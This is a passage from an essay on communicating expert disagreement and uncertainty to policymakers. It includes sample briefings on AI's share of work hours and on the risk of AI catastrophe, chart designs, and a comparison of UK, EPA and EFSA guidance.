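Ministers often want only the last of these. That is reasonable, because any decision implies some probability, and an adviser who refuses to give one leaves the minister to guess. But *Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, a chapter of the Analysts' Uncertainty Toolkit for the UK government, warns that caveats tend to get dropped as officials pass advice on, leaving only the central figure. One remedy is to put the spread in the same sentence as the average, as in "21.5% on average, though half the experts said less than 9%." Someone can still cut the second half, but they have to do it deliberately.

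### A briefing on work hours

Suppose a labor minister is considering a training program that is worth its full cost only if AI assists with at least 15% of work hours by 2030. The usual briefing would contain one sentence:

> Experts expect generative AI to assist with about 18% of US work hours in 2030, with a likely range of 7% to 35%.

A briefing that reports disagreement and uncertainty separately might read:

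> Generative AI assisted with about 4% of US work hours in late 2024. In 2025, a panel of experts forecast the share for 2030. The experts disagree with one another. A quarter of them expect 9% or less, and another quarter expect 30% or more. Each expert is also unsure, and a typical expert sees an even chance that the share will be between 9% and 28%. The experts differ mainly on how quickly employers will reorganize work around AI. The full training program will pay for itself if the higher forecasts are right, but it will cost more than it is worth if the lower ones are. The median forecast is 18%, with half the experts giving a lower figure and half a higher one.

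The figures are from Murphy and colleagues, but the training program and the point about employers are invented. A real adviser would look in the experts' written reasons for the question that divides them. Since the forecasts date from 2025, an adviser writing now should also ask for newer ones.

A minister who read only the usual sentence would probably notice that 18% is above 15% and approve the full program. The second briefing gives reasons to start with a smaller program and expand it if the share rises quickly. Researchers can measure the share each year, so the minister would not have to wait until 2030 to see whether it is rising quickly. Commissioning a study of how employers are using AI would also make sense. But even settling every disagreement would only reduce the standard deviation of the pooled forecast from about 22 points to 16, so the program should stay adjustable whatever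 the study finds.

### A briefing on the chance of a catastrophe

The second sample uses the survey by Saeri and colleagues, and the safety rule from the earlier example, which costs $4 billion and halves the risk. If a catastrophe costs $100 billion, the rule is worth having when the chance of one is above 8%. The usual sentence would be:

> Experts put the chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities will cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% (95% confidence interval: 16.9% to 26.4%).

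The alternative might read:

> Experts disagree widely about whether AI systems with dangerous capabilities will cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The middle estimate of the chance is about 9%. A quarter of the experts put it at 1% or less, and another quarter at 35% or more. The average is 21.5%, well above the middle estimate, because some experts gave very high estimates. The survey did not measure how firmly the experts hold these estimates. Some experts think AI does only what people build it to do, while others think dangerous abilities emerge as systems grow, whatever their designers intend. If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, about half the experts put the risk high enough to justify the proposed rule. If it would cost $1 trillion, about three quarters do.

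The quartiles, the median and the shares of experts who would support the rule are illustrative, because they come from the beta curve fitted earlier to the published average and its interval. An adviser should replace them with figures calculated from the survey's data. The reasons come from two experts' written comments, so an adviser would have to check how many other experts share them.

For a yes/no event, the sentence about uncertainty has to cover how easily new evidence would change an expert's estimate. Nobody asked the experts about this, and the briefing should state that, because a minister might otherwise assume that the experts who said 1% and 35% are equally open to changing their minds.

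About half the expert estimates are below 8%, but the whole interval in the usual sentence lies above it. A minister who took that interval for the range of expert opinion would wrongly conclude that every expert supports the rule and that a study would be a waste of money. If each expert is equally likely to be right, a study that showed which one is right would be worth up to about $1.5 billion, by the method used for panel B. The minister would then have good reason to look for such a study before making companies pay costs they can't recover. If there is no time for one, the average still favors the rule.

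### Three charts

The most useful chart has one horizontal line per expert, spanning their range, with a dot at the central estimate. The lines share one scale and are sorted by central estimate. Long lines show uncertainty, and dots that are far apart show disagreement. The unsure pair from the cost example would appear as two long lines that mostly overlap, and the divided pair as two short lines with a gap between them. A large panel can be thinned to fit on a page. For example, showing every tenth expert in order from a panel of 339 gives about 34 lines.

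For a yes/no event, a chart can show each expert's probability only as a single dot. In the survey that Adamczewski reanalyzed, researchers' estimates of the chance that machines could do every occupation by 2080 or 2100 clustered near zero and near 100%. A chart of dots shows both clusters, while the average falls in the gap between them. On an ordinary scale from 0 to 100%, estimates of 0.1% and 1% look the same. On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the probability by ten, 9% and 35% look close together and zero can't be shown. Printing the numbers beside the dots helps with both problems.

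A chart that gives each expert one line can make a fringe view look more common than it is. If an adviser invites one expert from each of five schools of thought, a school with 1% of the field gets a fifth of the lines. The adviser can print the expert's reason beside each line, along with the school's approximate share of the field if a survey provides one. Leaving out the fringe line would be worse, because that expert may have seen evidence that the others haven't. But the adviser should remove a line if the expert misread the question, which only a conversation with the expert will reveal.

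A pooled curve split by camp is better for showing how likely different outcomes are. The adviser draws the pooled distribution as an outline and fills it with one color per camp, so that each color's area matches that camp's share of the panel. The colors show how much each camp contributes to each part of the curve, even where the humps have merged. The toolkit also recommends a graph for distributions with two peaks, since the mean can be misleading. Its example is a university course in which some students study hard and others barely study, so few get the average mark.

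The adviser should assign experts to camps by their reasons, not their answers. Splitting a single group of experts at the median answer and coloring the halves differently produces a chart with two camps that don't exist. Coloring the pooled distribution by camp doesn't work for a yes/no event, because the pooled distribution is a single probability.

The third chart is a table of policy against camp. This one uses panel B and adds an invented narrow rule that costs $0.2 billion and cuts the risk by a quarter. The figures are expected losses in billions of dollars:

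| Policy | If the nine experts are right (1%) | If the tenth is right (91%) | Average, each expert counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 | 91 | 10 |
| Narrow rule | 0.95 | 68.45 | 7.7 |
| Full rule | 4.5 | 49.5 | 9 |

The narrow rule is better than no rule in both camps' columns, so the minister can reject doing nothing without deciding who is right. The camps disagree only about whether to go further, and a study could focus on that. The average also favors the narrow rule here. If the minister wants to give the tenth expert more or less weight, she can see the effect in the other columns.

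This table is also the best protection against interest groups that exploit open disagreement. A company that opposes all regulation could quote the nine experts who see little danger, but those experts' column also supports the narrow rule. Hiding the disagreement behind an average would probably not help for long, because opponents can find the dissenting experts and accuse the adviser of concealing them. No format will persuade everybody, though. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* notes that on controversial subjects, people are especially skeptical of an elicitation whose results contradict their own views.

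It may help to say what the government is doing about the disagreement. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019), written for EFSA's press officers, cites a study in which people accepted uncertainty more readily when it came from the scientific process than from government inaction. A briefing that names the question that divides the experts can also name the study that will address it.

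### What official guidance covers

Official guidance consistently recommends that advisers express uncertainty in numbers where they can. Morgan reports that when members of a committee of scientists advising the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on words, the lowest probability they associated with "likely" varied from member to member by a factor of about 10,000. Hart and colleagues tell EFSA's press officers never to replace a probability with words. Official guidance differs much more on what to do when the experts' numbers conflict.

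Like Keith, Morgan generally prefers showing the range of expert judgments to combining them. He doesn't explain how to summarize the range in one sentence, or what to tell an official who insists on one probability.

The UK toolkit, which the Government Actuary's Department (GAD) developed with other public bodies, gives more detailed advice on the page a minister sees. It recommends ranges over single figures, and two or three important caveats at the top instead of a long list. It also suggests an even number of scenarios, so that nobody mistakes the middle one for the most likely. But its chapter on presenting uncertainty doesn't discuss experts who disagree. An analyst could follow the advice on ranges and write "between 1% and 35%", and the minister would not learn whether the range came from one expert's uncertainty or a disagreement between two experts. *The AQuA Book* advises analysts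 to balance views across "all stakeholders and experts" and refers them to the toolkit for more on uncertainty.

EFSA's elicitation guidance requires a single distribution for each quantity, because EFSA's risk models need one as an input. The distribution should represent what a neutral, intelligent observer would think after hearing all the experts, who need not agree with it. The experts' individual judgments go into the technical documentation without names. EFSA decides how much of that documentation to include in its published assessments, and the guidance allows it to include only a brief summary. An official who reads the assessment could therefore see a single distribution and not learn that the experts disagreed widely.

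Hart and colleagues list eight forms in which EFSA's assessors may express uncertainty, from a plain description of its source to a full probability distribution, but none of them reports a split among experts. To prevent a common confusion, Hart and colleagues ask writers to make clear that "90% certain" is the experts' joint judgment and not the share of experts who agree. This wording only works if the experts have a joint judgment.

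Their advice on framing is also risky when experts are divided. For general readers, they recommend stating only how certain the experts are of the more likely outcome. For the average in the catastrophe survey, this would be "78.5% certain that there will be no catastrophe", which is accurate but easy to read as reassurance. The UK toolkit recommends giving both the chance of success and the chance of failure.

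EFSA could add a ninth form for split judgments. It should give the share of experts as a count and their certainty as a percentage, so that readers don't confuse the two: "Eight of the 12 experts were at least 90% certain that the additive is safe. The other four were less than 50% certain."
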